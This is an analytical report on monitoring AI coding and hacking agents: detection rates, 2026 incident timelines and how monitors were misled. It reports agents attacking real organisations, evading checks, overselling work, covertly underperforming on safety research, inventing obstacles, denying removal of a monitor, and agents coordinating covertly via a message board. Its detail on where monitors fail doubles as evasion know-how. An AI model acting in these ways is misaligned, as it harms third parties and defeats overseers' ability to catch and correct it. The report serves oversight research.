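| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | – |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model said it had caused harm | Flagged nothing |

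Auto mode did badly on the research model's transcript, perhaps because the transcript looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, in which participants break into a computer to find hidden text. Anthropic had told auto mode not to block the intended activities of such exercises. The classifier may have followed its instructions correctly, but they didn't account for an exercise that reached other people's systems.

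### When the agent's reasoning misleads the monitor

In the Mythos 5 incident, the agent uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and real computers installed it. The agent repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its environment was simulated. The offline monitor treated this as true and classified the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the tool calls and their results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1 percent to about 50 percent.

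At a 1 percent detection rate, a monitor that read every action of a long episode might still raise a few flags. These wouldn't make the episode stand out, since an earlier Anthropic monitor had flagged 1.2 percent of ordinary internal traffic. The difference between the lower and higher detection rates matters even more when the company monitors only a sample of calls. Where the monitor reads 0.2 percent of calls, a hypothetical attack with 1,000 calls would have about a 2 percent chance of producing at least one flag at the lower rate and a 63 percent chance at the higher one.

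A reader who ignored the agent's explanation could see evidence in the tool results that the systems were real. Anthropic showed individual tool results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier text, which included the agent's reasoning. These copies were much more likely than the original agent to take the results as signs of a real system.

Claude's written explanation misled people too. On July 30 Anthropic reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards this belief despite considerable evidence against it. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. A person reading the transcript would therefore not necessarily have corrected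 the monitor's mistake.

In other cases monitors need the reasoning, so hiding it from them is not a complete remedy. The research model spent a long time attacking a real company's systems while believing it was on a copy of the internet. It eventually realised its mistake, said so and stopped. The offline monitor flagged this transcript only when it could read the reasoning, perhaps because the actions alone didn't clearly show that anyone had been harmed.

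Other tests also favour showing monitors the agent's reasoning. Doing so raised the average catch rate for GPT-5 by 28 percentage points in SHUSHCAST. In MALT, METR found that it was essential for recognising sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the agent's code. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models frequently announced plans to cheat in their reasoning, in words as plain as "Let's hack". It also reports that when OpenAI penalised such thoughts in training, the models mostly went on cheating and hid their intentions, so companies have good reason to let monitors read the reasoning without penalising it in training.

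A company could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises a flag. This would have caught all three incidents in Anthropic's replay, but it would cost up to twice as much and produce more false flags. Three incidents are too few to show whether it is worthwhile. Anthropic has instead added another offline classifier with instructions aimed at incidents like these, and says it will soon make its monitoring more robust to biased reasoning.

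Replays are also weak because they test only the course of events that happened, as the research model's transcript shows. Anthropic restarted the model many times from the point where it had backed down, and it backed down again in only about 5.5 percent of the reruns. In most of the others it kept attacking. If it also failed to mention any harm in those reruns, the offline monitor would probably have missed them. This incident counts as caught in the replay, but the recorded run may have been much easier to catch than a typical run of the same attack.

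### What employees noticed

Companies can also check what their monitors flag against what the agents' users report. OpenAI did this and found that its monitor had flagged everything employees reported. According to LLMBase, about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts over the same period, so the monitor also found much that employees hadn't reported.

Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch some, mark and release them, then count how many marked animals appear in a second catch. Suppose employees report 20 misaligned episodes and the monitor correctly flags 200, including all 20. The standard estimate of the total is 20 × 200 / 20, or 200, which implies that the monitor missed none.

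The estimate assumes that the monitor is no more likely to flag an episode employees noticed than any other misaligned episode. If employees and the monitor both mainly catch obvious failures, as GovAI suspects, the true total could be far higher. The employees' sample is also small, at 20 cases. Even if those cases were typical of all misaligned episodes, a monitor that missed 14 percent of such episodes would still have a 5 percent chance of flagging all 20.

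Employees' reports are most useful when they describe something the monitor missed. OpenAI published an example in November 2026, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra was adding unnecessary preliminary steps to safety and alignment work, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created. In most of these sessions its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

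OpenAI first became aware of the problem with GPT-6 Astra on August 20, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. One researcher had spent days trying to get Astra to help evaluate sabotage by AI models, and the project moved quickly after they switched to a different model. The monitor could read Astra's transcripts, but the researcher had also seen how another model handled the same work.

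To measure the effect, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with technically identical code. It changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on improving AI capabilities. It used a hidden checklist to score how much of the work Astra had done. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items in the safety version and 16 percent in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference between the two.

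These percentages suggest why a monitor would struggle with a single transcript. Astra left 90 of every 100 checklist items unfinished in the safety version, but it would have left about 84 unfinished anyway. Only six of the 90, or about 7 percent, can be attributed to how OpenAI described the task, so a monitor that found an unfinished item would usually be looking at an ordinary failure to do difficult work.

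OpenAI also measured how much of the gap remained after it removed runs with various warning signs:

| Runs left out | Remaining gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 percentage points |
| Explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also runs whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also runs whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Users can see explicit refusals, so a monitor is needed only for the remaining 5 points of the gap. Removing every run in which the agent said it had decided to hold back reduced the gap by only 0.3 points. This suggests that a monitor could recognise all such statements and still miss nearly all of the underperformance.

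A monitor could look for ethical doubt instead, since removing the runs that expressed it closed most of the gap. But this broader monitor would raise about 30 times as many flags. In employees' everyday use of Codex, Astra expressed some ethical doubt in its reasoning for 7.9 percent of safety-related tasks, while a stated decision to silently withhold help appeared in only 0.25 percent of safety requests. Many of the flagged runs would be harmless, because a model can have doubts, resolve them and do the job properly. People could use the flags to decide which finished work to check, but the flags alone would be poor evidence of misconduct.

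OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. The gap grew by half when OpenAI told the model to be careful, which fits that explanation. A model that knowingly does less than its user asked, and conceals it, is still misaligned by the definition used here. Runs in which the model worked less well without deciding to are harder to classify, and transcripts may not contain enough information to tell the two cases apart.

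The problem also shows that a drop in flags can mean either that an agent misbehaves less or that it misbehaves in ways the monitor doesn't recognise. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as Sol, and OpenAI presented this as one sign that Astra was better aligned. That may well be true of the behaviour the monitor was looking for, but Astra also had a problem that Sol didn't, and the monitors had failed to flag it in real use.

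OpenAI had acknowledged this limitation when it released Astra, writing in the system card that it "would likely be unable to catch" the model if it tried to sandbag covertly, according to Transformer, a publication about AI. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was already worried that Astra was sabotaging safety work it didn't like.

IT之家 reports that OpenAI is now developing evaluations and monitors for covert underperformance. Comparisons like the one between Astra and Sol could help, because a company can give the same task to two models, or to one model under two descriptions, and look for differences that no single transcript would show. Users' reactions could also help. Sheahan describes using a reasoning model to find unknown kinds of misalignment from how users respond in later messages. Such a monitor might have detected researchers repeatedly asking Astra to remove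 obstacles it had invented. It would have no evidence to use when a researcher believed the obstacle was real and gave up.

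## How often misaligned episodes turn up in large sets of transcripts

Several companies and research groups have searched large sets of transcripts for misaligned episodes, and have reported rates from about one session in 50 to fewer than one transcript in a million. Each rate depends on what the searchers counted as misconduct, which transcripts they searched, and how many cases they missed.

### Anthropic's search for attacks on real systems

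Anthropic has twice searched its stored transcripts for cases in which Claude models attacked real computers. It began with roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To disclose any incidents quickly, it used an agentic search, in which AI agents choose where to look instead of applying the same test to every transcript. This turned up three incidents, which the company announced in July 2026. The search also missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff came across these while gathering material for METR, scanned them, and found a fourth incident.

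The search apparently never reached those transcripts. Such a gap is harder to notice than a misjudged transcript, because the results look complete unless somebody separately checks that the search covered every relevant run.

Anthropic's second scan, described earlier, covered about 481 million transcripts. These included all the transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (the group that tests models for dangerous abilities), many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, reinforcement learning environments, and the logs of subagents. The first pass searched all of them for web addresses and public IP addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent, for Claude to review. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need more than 750 working years to do the same review. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

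This design suited Anthropic's question because an agent that attacks an outside system over the internet will usually leave that system's address in its transcript, either in a command or in the result. The first pass could therefore discard 98 percent of the transcripts and probably miss few attacks.

The scan was much less suited to finding other kinds of misconduct, because an agent can sabotage code, lie about a test result or delete a colleague's files without going online. Claude would have received such a transcript only if it contained an internet address, and even then Claude was presumably looking for unauthorised access. The scan also provides little information about milder cases, because Anthropic reported only that it found nothing else of similar or worse severity. In October Anthropic disclosed four types of unintended action by its models, including submitting forms on real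 websites, according to Diario TI (2026).

The second pass may also have had a weakness, because the reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident had already misled one of Anthropic's monitors. Claude picked out that incident in the scan, but by then Anthropic knew what it looked like and could write Claude's instructions with it in mind.

A first pass can also look for many kinds of failure at once by using users' reactions, as in the method Sheahan describes. OpenAI finds that ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse are roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave. This narrows the search much less than looking for internet addresses does. If 1 percent of all conversations contained a breach, about 98 percent of those the first pass selected would still contain none.

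The two Anthropic scans also show how much a rate depends on its denominator. The first three incidents involved six runs, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs of one evaluation. That is six runs in 141,000, or one in 23,500. The fourth incident brought the total to seven in 481 million, or one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because Anthropic added a huge number of transcripts from situations in which such an attack was unlikely or impossible, not because the models behaved better.

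Neither rate measures what a model does when the circumstances do arise. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems. Still, context-dependent misalignment can be common in the few situations that bring it out even when it is almost absent on average.

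### Severe misconduct in everyday coding sessions

Researchers who looked for two kinds of misconduct in 8,600 real coding sessions found much higher rates. Some sessions came from their own use of coding agents and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers. The collection held 6,000 sessions with 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session, when its creators described it, and it has grown since.

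The researchers called the first kind "monitor evasion". It covers any case in which an agent weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission, not just avoiding an AI monitor. For example, the agent might skip a required code review or loosen a test that its code had failed. The second kind, "overselling", means making the work seem more complete or better tested to the user than the transcript shows.

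A case counted as severe if the misconduct was blatant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use. Severe monitor evasion appeared in 1.9 percent of the public sessions and severe overselling in 1.8 percent. In one example, a project's rules required another person to approve any change to the main code. The agent switched the rule off, merged its own work and switched the rule back on. In another, a faulty tool returned blank answers to sixteen questions meant for the user. The agent made up the answers, recorded them as the user's decisions and saved them for other agents to follow.

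Claude Opus 5 judged the 8,600 sessions using a detailed rubric for each kind of misconduct, and no person read them all. Claude Fable drafted the rubrics from a short description of the behaviour and some annotated transcripts, and the researchers edited the drafts. They tried each rubric on 100 randomly chosen sessions, checked a selection of the cases marked severe, and compared the results with a small set they had labelled themselves. Later they added a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to challenge every severe verdict. It made the best argument that the agent had not committed the misconduct, then decided whether the verdict should stand. The researchers looked at the disagreements and revised the rubrics again.

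This care was necessary because severe cases are uncommon. If the judge wrongly called 1 percent of the other sessions severe, those errors would make up about half of the 1.9 percent. The rubrics also required the judge to excuse honest mistakes and to call a case severe only if the transcript contained strong evidence. These choices make the reported cases more believable, but they probably caused the judge to miss some real ones.

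Omissions were especially hard to catch because the judge has to check the entire transcript to establish that an agent never ran a required review. The researchers decided not to measure laziness, partly for this reason, so these figures would largely exclude the quiet underperformance that OpenAI's researchers noticed in GPT-6 Astra.

The 1.9 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for coding agents in general. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from one developer's sessions, possibly because that developer had written detailed review rules, which gave the agents more rules to break. Without those sessions, the rate might be closer to 1 percent. On the other hand, many sessions had no checks to evade. If only half of all sessions had checks, the rate among those would be nearly 4 percent.

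Some of the cases may not have been misaligned episodes either. One agent repeatedly overrode the protections on a project's main code, but the user kept giving it changes to make and may have been happy to skip the usual process. The researchers also couldn't always tell from a transcript how much a skipped test mattered.

In many of the severe evasion cases, the agent seemed to be rushing to finish. It would describe a change as small and decide that skipping the check was "pragmatic". This is recklessness more than scheming, but it still counts as misalignment under this report's definition if the agent knew the user wanted the check.

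Another group analysed 20,574 coding sessions using a different definition. It counted misalignment only where a developer had corrected the agent or objected to what it did, so it would not count a false report that the user believed.

### Rates from Anthropic's own monitors

Anthropic has published much lower rates for its internal use of Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes findings from training and from offline monitoring of agents used by Anthropic's staff. Most of the monitoring results concern early versions, which Anthropic trained further before releasing the model to a small group of partners.

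| Behaviour | Reported rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around network restrictions to reach the internet | About 0.05% | Training episodes |
| Succeeding in this | About 0.01% | Training episodes |
| Trying to get around restrictions to achieve a user's goal | Below 0.01% | Completions |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably wanted | Below 0.01% | Completions |
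| Clearly dishonest behaviour | Below 0.0002% | Completions |
| Clear cover-ups | Below one in a million | Claude Code transcripts |

The training figures come from a review of several hundred thousand transcripts. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Researchers read some of the summaries and the transcripts behind them. The other figures come from the offline monitoring pipeline.

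A cover-up is an episode in which an agent did something it appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. In one case, an early version of the model came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a method it had been told not to use. It reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate, and worked out a separate one. Anthropic found no clear cover-ups by the final version, but warns that the rate could be higher in settings where a cover-up is a more obvious option.

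The rate of one in a million includes only the cases the pipeline found, so the true rate could be higher. These cases are probably harder to find than most, because an agent that covers up what it did is trying to leave a transcript that looks normal. If the pipeline found only one in five cases, the true rate could be as high as one in 200,000.

Rates per completion can also make misbehaviour look rarer than it is, because an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one episode. If 0.01 percent of completions involved an attempt to get around a restriction, and the attempts were spread evenly, about 2 percent of episodes with 200 completions would contain at least one. That is close to the 1.9 percent rate of severe evasion in the public coding sessions. The share of episodes would be lower if attempts cluster, as they probably do, since an agent that has hit an obstacle may try several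 ways past it. The behaviours counted also differ in kind and seriousness, but rates of 0.01 percent and 1.9 percent may be much closer than they look.

The card also reports "a few dozen significant incidents" during internal use, but not how many episodes they came from. The number of incidents may be more useful than any of the percentages for judging how much harm occurred.

### Alerts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

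OpenAI's monitoring system covered tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in its first five months, according to IT Brief Australia. OpenAI reported that no real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity level, which is reserved for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming, in which a model works towards a hidden goal of its own. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from deliberate internal tests.

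"Tens of millions" could mean about 20 to 90 million, so between one in 20,000 and one in 90,000 trajectories had a moderate alert. The rate for ordinary work was lower because of the tests.

Less serious misconduct may have been far more common. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* lists the most frequent types as circumventing restrictions, deception and concealed uncertainty, each in less than 1 percent of traffic. One percent of 20 million trajectories is 200,000, or 200 times the number of moderate alerts, but the real number could be much smaller because the company gives only an upper limit.

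A count of the most severe alerts can also miss cases that a company takes seriously. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October. One involved the agent that silenced security alerts because its user had asked it not to post on Slack. In the other, an agent copying part of a software system left out the monitor, although another agent had told it never to disable monitoring. When the user asked, it denied removing the monitor. OpenAI rated neither case P0, its top level at the time and the only one that immediately alerts its security team.

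People who read the same transcript can disagree about what it contains. In one case, an automated script asked an OpenAI agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent eventually began telling whoever was on the other end to delete files. In *OpenAI how we monitor internal coding agents*, OpenAI thought the agent was extremely confused, but one reader thought it was seriously trying to stop the script. A count of attempts to manipulate users would include this episode only under the second reading.

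OpenAI reported no real cases of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging in the same period, which is some evidence that blatant cases were rare in its coding work. The strength of that evidence depends on the share of real cases the monitor catches, and Diario TI notes that OpenAI's description of its newer system gives no detection rates. OpenAI does say that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors based on two other models in the same family. The number of alerts could therefore rise simply because a company installed a better monitor.

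Google DeepMind's figures are the least detailed. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) reports that a prototype monitor analysed roughly a million tasks by coding agents and sent suspicious findings to people for review. DeepMind says that most flagged events "do not stem from adversarial intent", and that more often the agent had misunderstood its instructions or been overeager to achieve the user's goal. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the same account. Neither article reports how many tasks the monitor flagged, so readers can't calculate a rate.

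The result is also less reassuring than it may sound, because "most" could mean 51 percent or 99 percent. And the summary groups honest misunderstandings with overeagerness, which can be reckless, as when an agent rushing to finish deletes data it was told to keep. Reviewers would need to separate the two to estimate how many of the flagged tasks were misaligned episodes.

### Reading the logs of the Hugging Face attack

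Outside investigators have had one chance to read a large set of transcripts from a known incident. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from the roughly 1,300 transcripts and the message board mentioned earlier.

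OpenAI initially gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simple text search for the location of the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

They then tested how complete the larger collection was by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. Most transcripts had small gaps, however, so they estimated that the records captured a bit over 90 percent of that activity. This test worked because the message board was a separate record of what the agents had done. Anthropic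 had no such record to check its scan against, apart from the four incidents it already knew about.

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. The investigators couldn't read them in the six days they spent at OpenAI, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the analysis, often with large numbers of subagents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of findings. The investigators tried to check samples of this work, but the excerpts were hard to understand without the long sequence of events around them, and the AI-written reports often didn't highlight what mattered most. METR says the investigators had to rely heavily on the agents' judgement.

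METR caught some serious errors. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that it missed other errors.

The AI reviewers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they reviewed. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The reviewer's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewer thought the first might even have been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators saw no sign that either reviewer had lied. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the attack, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents, and METR says it could not rule out deliberately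 misleading analysis.

METR thinks that human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. The same trade-off applies to any search of millions of transcripts. Reviewers who consistently read transcripts too charitably would lower the measured rate of misconduct, and having them read more would not correct it.

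The investigation's results also depended heavily on definitions. A search with strict criteria found that at least 20 percent of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50 percent. A search for agents that had falsified part of their record found 96, or about 7 percent, but missed several known cases.

The share of agents that joined the attack depends just as much on which agents one counts. The 700 that joined were at most a few percent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI started, but 58 percent of the 1,200 that used the message board. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in.

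### Why the rates differ so much

The table compares the main results, each converted to the form "one case in N". The figures for the two Anthropic scans are based on the number of runs involved.

| Source | What it counts | Where | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of 8,600 sessions | Severe weakening of checks | Public coding sessions | 1 in 53 |
| System card | Attempts to get around network restrictions | Training of Mythos Preview | About 1 in 2,000 |
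| OpenAI | Moderate alerts, including tests | Internal coding work | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90,000 |
| Anthropic's first scan | Attacks on real systems | Cybersecurity evaluations with possible internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
| System card | Clear cover-ups | Internal use of Claude Code | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Anthropic's second scan | Attacks on real systems | Evaluations, training and other logs | 1 in 69 million |

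The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of more than a million, but they don't contradict each other, because the sources measured different things and modest differences multiply. For example, the rate of severe evasion in public sessions is at least 19,000 times the rate of cover-ups at Anthropic. Three invented figures show how such a gap could arise. If only one in 100 severe evasion cases involved a deliberate cover-up, agents misbehaved ten times as often in the public sessions, and Anthropic's pipeline found one cover-up in 20, the rates would differ by a factor of 20,000.

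Differences in definition and severity are the easiest to see because the sources describe what they counted. Skipping a code review is common in ordinary software work, including among people, while breaking into another company's computers is rare under any definition.

Differences in the models and users studied are harder to judge. The public sessions involved several models, used by developers with their own habits and rules, while Anthropic measured early versions of one model used by its own employees. The researchers who analysed the public sessions advise against comparing models even within their own data, because developers used each model for different tasks. Safeguards also affect the rates. OpenAI points out that when a safeguard blocks an action, the company learns less about what the agent would have done next. A company with a strict live monitor may therefore record fewer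 completed acts of misconduct than one that lets its agents continue.

Recall is the least certain factor. All the company figures count only what monitors or reviewers found, with no correction for what they missed. The high rates may instead be overstated, because false positives can make up a large part of them.

### Expected numbers over a year

The hypothetical deployment used earlier, with 10 million episodes a week, would run 520 million a year. If severe monitor evasion were as common there as in the public coding sessions, it would occur in about 9.9 million episodes a year, or 27,000 a day. Halving the rate to allow for the one developer with so many cases would still leave nearly 5 million a year.

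At the system card's rate, there would be fewer than 520 cover-ups a year, or at most ten a week. If the monitoring pipeline recognised only 36 percent of cases, as in the earlier example, the true number could be as high as 1,400 a year.

People who read 50 transcripts a week read 2,600 a year. That is enough to read all the cover-ups, if the monitor flags them and the filter passes them on. It is enough to read only about one in 3,800 cases of severe evasion, so the company would have to handle nearly all of those automatically or leave them unaddressed.

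These yearly totals are reliable only if cases arrive at a steady pace, and the Hugging Face attack shows that they may not. About 700 agents joined that attack within days, after one found a way in and told the others. Nobody could have predicted this from the average over the preceding months.

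## How known incidents came to light

Reports of individual incidents can show how long a failure went unnoticed and who noticed it first. Searches of large transcript collections produce failure rates but don't show these details. AI companies and their testers disclosed many incidents in 2026, and the table lists eight of them.

| What happened | Where | When it happened | When somebody noticed | How |
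|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems | Anthropic cybersecurity evaluation | January | August | Staff came across the transcripts while gathering material for METR |
| Three other Claude models broke into three organisations | Anthropic cybersecurity evaluations | From April | July 23–24 | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI agents set up a message board, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI training runs and cybersecurity evaluations | May to July | First signs in late May, link to Hugging Face on July 20 | Staff observation, security alerts, then contact with Hugging Face |
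| Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project | UK AI Security Institute test | July | Reported August 4 | The institute was running the test |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip | Anthropic's automated test on random web pages | July 18 | September 28 | Anthropic found it and told the police |
| An OpenAI model reached the internet | Training run | September | Within 15 minutes | A monitor |
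| Claude agents refused parts of a task | Work assigned by Anthropic | No date given | Three days later | Manual review |
| An agent deleted a large number of jobs | Unlogged internal use at Anthropic | No date given | No date given | The damage |

### Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own evaluation transcripts for anything similar, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents. The earliest was from April, so the evidence had been in the company's records for up to three months.

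All the exercises came from Irregular, a company that builds evaluations for Anthropic. Claude's task in each was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had internet access. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it found one it could break into.

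Outsiders came closest to catching Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had run it, including a security company's scanner that installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's systems. The package's removal didn't lead anyone to Anthropic, which told PyPI about the attack after its own search. Anthropic initially reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

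Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic's later assessment, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to step in. Offline monitoring sampled only 0.2 percent of calls on the surface involved, according to ai.rud.is. At one call a minute, a ten-hour run would contain 600 calls, and the sample would have about a 70 percent chance of including at least one of them. The monitor may therefore have received fragments of these runs, but a single call from an attack on a real company could easily have looked like part of the exercise.

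Anthropic's first search for this kind of attack missed the January incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Staff found the incident in August only because METR was preparing an independent investigation and needed transcripts. The delay of about seven months is the longest in the table.

Anthropic also took time to recognise what kind of failure it had found. On July 30 it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By August 31 it attributed them to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This report's definition counts reckless attacks on real systems as misaligned episodes, so for about a month the public account largely attributed misaligned episodes to a faulty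 setup.

The company attributes the late discovery to relying largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, and paying too little attention to monitoring evaluations. It now asks partners who test its models with reduced safeguards to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. It also asks them to run a continuous monitor that is given the limits of the exercise and ends the run if the agent exceeds them.

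### What OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face attack

People at OpenAI saw parts of the problem almost two months before they understood it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the agents' message board to May 12, when an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed. The agent left a note in Artifactory, a store of software packages that many agents shared, asking for the file. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and adding their own. By May 26, agents had also found a way to make Artifactory fetch material from the internet.

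Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. But the leaders responsible for security incidents in early July didn't know about the board or understand its significance.

On June 27 a security tool raised an alert because something in the research environment was testing many network connections to see which would respond. Staff traced the activity to agents in the ExploitGym evaluation, which were using Artifactory as a message board and a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The alert was correct and the responders had worked out much of what was happening, so the failure was in their judgement. The agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before.

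The next sign came late on July 4, when the agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused it to fail. Another alert followed on July 5, and this time responders found an unauthorised user account and evidence of a takeover. They took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about. Rebuilding Artifactory happened to erase the message board, but OpenAI had not dealt with the agents' tendency to find ways to communicate. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had built a new board by writing messages in folder names.

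The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. According to attacksurfaceai's *what happened*, the public then knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose it was. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

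OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face intrusion because of a separate attack. On July 19 a security tool flagged unusual use of credentials by agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. It might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI from that name, but it's much less clear that OpenAI would have made the link from its own alerts.

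OpenAI identified its agents' role nine days after they first ran commands at Hugging Face, 23 days after the June alert, and about eight weeks after the internal team's observation. During the clean-up, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages.

The investigation into the July attack also uncovered incidents nobody had been looking for. In May, agents in an unrelated research workload found six exposed Hugging Face credentials online and used them to create a repository on the site. One agent also set up an application there to relay web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the much larger July attack, but it might never have found the activity without investigating that attack.

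Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". According to the post, they didn't because the company's misalignment monitors weren't running on these evaluations and its process for escalating early warnings was weak.

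OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had applied on June 27, the run should have stopped, because the alert was real. But the rule covers only alerts that somebody has rated as most severe, and the on-call staff evidently didn't think the activity was that serious.

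### The tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic had told the agent that sent the false tip, Claude Haiku 4.5, to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The agent wasn't trying to hack anything. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, it submitted a form on a police website about unsolved murders, claiming to remember someone who matched the description near the scene.

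On September 28, after 72 days, Anthropic discovered that Claude had submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide. It told the police on October 7. They hadn't known about the tip until then, according to Anderson (2026), *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. The police then found the tip in the website's records, where the system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

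The spam filter kept the tip from wasting detectives' time, but it also blocked the most likely way for an outsider to notice the failure. A detective who followed up the tip might have found that no person had sent it. Even then, the police would have had no obvious way to trace it to an AI company.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* quotes the police as calling the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic reported the incident nine days after finding it, so nearly all of the delay was in detection. The police statement doesn't explain how the company found the tip. Anthropic told the police it had ended the automated testing process and added a validation step for future tests.

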